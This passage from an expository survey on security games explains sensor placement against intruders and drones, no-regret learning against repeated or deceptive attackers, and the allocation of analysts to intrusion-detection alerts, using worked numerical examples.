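where ε is the largest amount by which the presence of other sensors can increase a sensor's benefit. With diminishing returns, ε would be zero. It can be positive here because a sensor that covers one of two doors may achieve nothing until another covers the second door.

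The paper proves an upper limit on ε that is at least twice *v*\*. With this limit, the formula gives a negative number for two or more sensors, which is not a useful guarantee. Estimates of ε from simulations were much smaller. The better evidence for the greedy method comes from tests in a simulated building with nine rooms, 14 possible sensor locations and 50 intruder paths. With one to five sensors, the greedy placement achieved an average of 92% of the best game value and was optimal in more than half of the cases.

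### Sensors that move in response to a drone's route

In *A Surveillance Evasion Game with Continuous Sensor Redeployment via Bilevel Optimization*, Kim, Pant and colleagues (2026) study a drone that tries to cross a guarded area undetected. The operator mounts sensors on building walls and can slide them to any point along the edges. Some sensors detect in all directions, while others sweep back and forth, leaving gaps that the drone can use if it times its movement well. The drone's planner knows the sensors' positions and sweeping patterns.

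The method alternates between the two players. It finds a route with a low chance of detection, moves the sensors to increase the chance of detecting a drone on that route, then finds a new route and repeats. With the pump and the valve, this procedure would cycle forever. Here it can settle because positions and routes change gradually, but it sometimes cycles and has to restart from a new random placement.

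In 500 simulated trials, the average detection probability rose from 0.10 with randomly placed sensors to 0.42 with optimized ones, though random placement is an easy standard to beat. Kim and colleagues report that 96.8% of the trials converged, but they also describe a cycle in only one of the 500, and these figures are inconsistent.

They also built a scale model of an airfield with three cameras and a small drone. According to the detection model, the cameras in their original positions had a 68% chance of detecting a drone on a straight route. Moving the cameras raised the chance to 96%, and the drone's best new route lowered it only to 95%.

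A solution of this kind is stable only against small changes, so a completely different route might be much safer for the drone. The calculation took 97 seconds on average, and the sensors change position between rounds of the calculation, not while the drone is in the air. The resulting placement is fixed and assumes that the attacker can see it. Kim and colleagues do not consider whether choosing randomly among several placements and keeping the choice secret would protect the area better.

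### Learning from repeated attacks

An operator who faces many attacks can adjust the placement probabilities after each one. The usual measure of success is regret, the operator's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed placement in hindsight. A learning method is called no-regret if its average regret per attack approaches zero as the number of attacks grows.

Suppose an operator has one sensor for two pumps, A and B, each with a criticality weight of 1. Each pump also has an attack weight, which starts at 1 and doubles after each attack on that pump. Each day, the operator places the sensor at random, with probabilities proportional to the attack weights. The attacker knows these probabilities and attacks the pump that is less likely to have the sensor, or pump A if they are equal.

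| Day | Chance that the sensor is at A | Chance that the sensor is at B | Attack | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | A | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | B | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | A | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | B | 2/3 |

The expected loss over four days is 2.33. A sensor fixed at either pump would have missed two of the four attacks, so the regret is 0.33, or 0.08 a day. Multiplying the weights by 1.1 instead of 2 would reduce the regret to about 0.01 a day, but the operator would adapt more slowly to an attacker with a fixed habit. After five consecutive attacks on pump A, the sensor would be there 62% of the time, compared with 97% with doubling. With a well-chosen factor, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of attacks, so the average regret halves each time the number of attacks quadruples.

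The operator has to randomize for this to work. If the sensor always went to the pump with the most attacks so far, an attacker who knew the rule would succeed every day, even though a sensor fixed at one of the pumps would have detected at least half of the attacks.

For any sequence of attacks in a zero-sum game, some fixed placement loses at most *V* per attack on average. A learning operator's average loss is therefore at most *V* plus the average regret, a slightly worse guarantee than that of the equilibrium placement. Learning helps when attackers play badly. If every attack is on pump A, the learning operator's average loss approaches zero, while an operator who keeps using the equilibrium placement loses 1/2 per attack.

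### Attacks discovered late or never

The doubling rule assumes that the operator learns of every attack by the next day, but contamination may come to light only when people fall ill. If the news always arrives *d* days late, the operator can run *d* + 1 copies of the learning method and use them in turn. Each copy then has its latest results before its next turn. If regret over *T* days is normally at most *c*√*T*, each copy's regret is at most *c*√(*T*/(*d* + 1)), and the total is at most

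(*d* + 1) × *c*√(*T*/(*d* + 1)) = *c*√((*d* + 1)*T*).

A delay of six days therefore raises the limit on regret by a factor of √7, or about 2.6.

Learning is harder if the operator never discovers the attacks that the sensors miss. A day without a detection might mean that nobody attacked, or that the sensor was in the wrong place. *Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge* (Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings, 2016) addresses this by counting each observed attack more than once. If a patrol has a 1/4 probability of being at a target and finds an attack there, the operator counts it as four attacks. The patrol finds one in four attacks on average, so the count is right on average. These estimates vary widely when the probability is very small, so the operator also spends some days checking targets at random.

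Their method needs no knowledge of the payoffs or of how the attacker behaves, although the attacker must not see the current day's patrols. Regret still grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, but the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With 100 targets, ten patrols and one attack a day, their formula allows a regret of up to about 348 detections out of 365 attacks in the first year, and about 1,100 out of 3,650 over ten years.

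The method did better in simulations with 100 targets and ten patrols. One simulated attacker knew all the payoffs and always chose the best response to the average of past patrols. Against this attacker, even with 15 attacks per round, the average regret after 1,000 rounds was about 1.2 per round, where stopping one attack is worth at most 1. The method also slightly outperformed a standard behavioral model against this attacker, although that model had the attacker's payoffs and full attack records.

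### Attackers with unknown aims

Xu and colleagues' definition of regret treats past attacks as fixed, but attackers who observe the placement probabilities would have chosen other targets if those probabilities had been different. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) accounts for this. The operator faces a sequence of attackers, each of a type from a known list, but doesn't know which type will come next. The paper measures regret against the fixed placement that would have done best against the same attackers if they could change targets in response to it.

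In the earlier example, one patrol guards either a monument or a power station, and the operator loses 1 if an attack on the monument succeeds and 4 if an attack on the power station succeeds. Suppose there are two types of attacker. Publicity seekers value the monument at 2 and the power station at 1, while saboteurs value the monument at 1 and the power station at 2. If the patrol is at the monument with probability *p*, publicity seekers attack the monument when *p* is below 2/3, and saboteurs attack it only when *p* is below 1/3.

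Standard learning methods do not apply directly because *p* can take infinitely many values and the operator's loss jumps when an attacker type switches targets. Balcan and colleagues observed that between these jumps, the loss from any sequence of attackers is linear in the placement probabilities. The best placement is therefore at or just beside a point where some type switches targets or where the probabilities reach a limit. In this example, the operator has to compare only two placements.

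| Probability that the patrol is at the monument | Loss from a publicity seeker | Loss from a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Just below 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Just below 2/3 | 0.33 | 2.67 |

The placement just below 2/3 is better only if more than six in seven attackers are publicity seekers, so the operator has to learn how common each type is.

If the operator can identify each attacker's type afterward, Balcan and colleagues' method has a regret of at most a constant times

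√(*T* *n*² *k* log(*nk*)),

where *T* is the number of attacks, *n* the number of targets and *k* the number of types. If the operator sees only which target each attacker chose, the limit is a constant times

*T*^(2/3) *nk* log^(1/3)(*nk*).

Halving the average regret then takes eight times as many attacks, instead of four times as many, because the operator incurs losses by experimenting. When *p* is just below 1/3, both types attack the monument, so the operator learns nothing about the attacker's type from an attack there. When *p* is 1/2, only the saboteurs attack the power station, so the operator can distinguish the types but loses 2 whenever a saboteur arrives.

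Balcan and colleagues proved that if attackers are not limited to a list of types, no learning method can avoid regret that grows in proportion to the number of attacks, even when the operator identifies every attacker afterward.

Their method must also track a number of placements that grows exponentially with the number of targets. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) gives a faster method, which needs only a program that finds the best placement for a known mixture of types. Its average regret is at most 2√(*k*/*T*), or 0.2 after 400 attacks by four types, if the operator's payoffs lie between 0 and 1. *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) builds on the same idea and finds the placements with the solver behind ARMOR, the Los Angeles airport scheduler.

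In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one strikes change from round to round. The operator sees only the combined outcome of each round. Regret over *T* rounds still grows no faster than √*T*, and they proved that no method can improve on this rate in general. However, the operator must know the payoffs of every attacker type, and the result does not cover sensors with overlapping monitoring sets because the model treats targets as separate.

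All of these models for unknown types assume that each attacker does what is best that day. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, point out that a patient attacker may accept worse results now to mislead the operator. In the monument example, a saboteur could attack the monument for months to look like a publicity seeker. Once the operator had raised *p* to almost 2/3, the saboteur could switch to the power station and gain 4/3 per attack, twice as much as when *p* is just below 1/3. Haghtalab and colleagues propose learning methods that tolerate some misleading feedback. An operator who keeps to the equilibrium placement of a zero-sum game cannot be misled in this way, but gives up the chance to exploit attackers' mistakes.

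### Deciding which alerts to investigate

Computer security teams face a similar problem without a physical network, in which they allocate analysts' time instead of sensors. Intrusion-detection software often raises far more alerts than analysts can investigate, and most are false alarms. The attacker chooses a kind of attack, which raises one type of alert, and the operator decides how many alerts of each type to investigate.

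Suppose type *i* produces *N*(*i*) alerts a day, one of which may be a real attack that would cause a loss of *w*(*i*) if nobody investigated it. Analysts can investigate *b* alerts a day and choose at random among alerts of the same type. The threshold formula for separate monitoring sets then gives the fraction of each type's alerts to investigate, but each type uses up the budget once for every alert. The game value is therefore the *V* that satisfies

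Σ *N*(*i*) max(0, 1 − *V*/*w*(*i*)) = *b*.

The following example has 60 investigations a day.

| Alert type | Weight | Alerts a day | Average number investigated | Chance of investigating a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 1 | 40 | 26.7 | 2/3 |
| Email server | 0.5 | 100 | 33.3 | 1/3 |
| Printer | 0.2 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The game value is 1/3. If the analysts instead investigated every database alert first and used their remaining time on email alerts, an attack on the email server would go unnoticed four times in five and cause an expected loss of 0.4. If they chose at random among all 440 alerts, an attack on the database would cause an expected loss of 0.86.

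The number of false alarms matters here because an analyst has to investigate alerts one at a time, whereas a sensor covers its whole monitoring set at once, however many less critical components the set includes. If better software cut the email alerts from 100 a day to 20, the game value would fall from 0.33 to 0.19. With the original software, the team would need about 110 investigations a day to reach the same value.

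An attacker can also trigger false alarms deliberately. An extra 100 email alerts a day would raise the game value to 0.41, even if the analysts knew about them and adjusted their schedule. The analysts would also have to choose that schedule before knowing how many alerts would arrive that day, a constraint that is not included in the simple formula.
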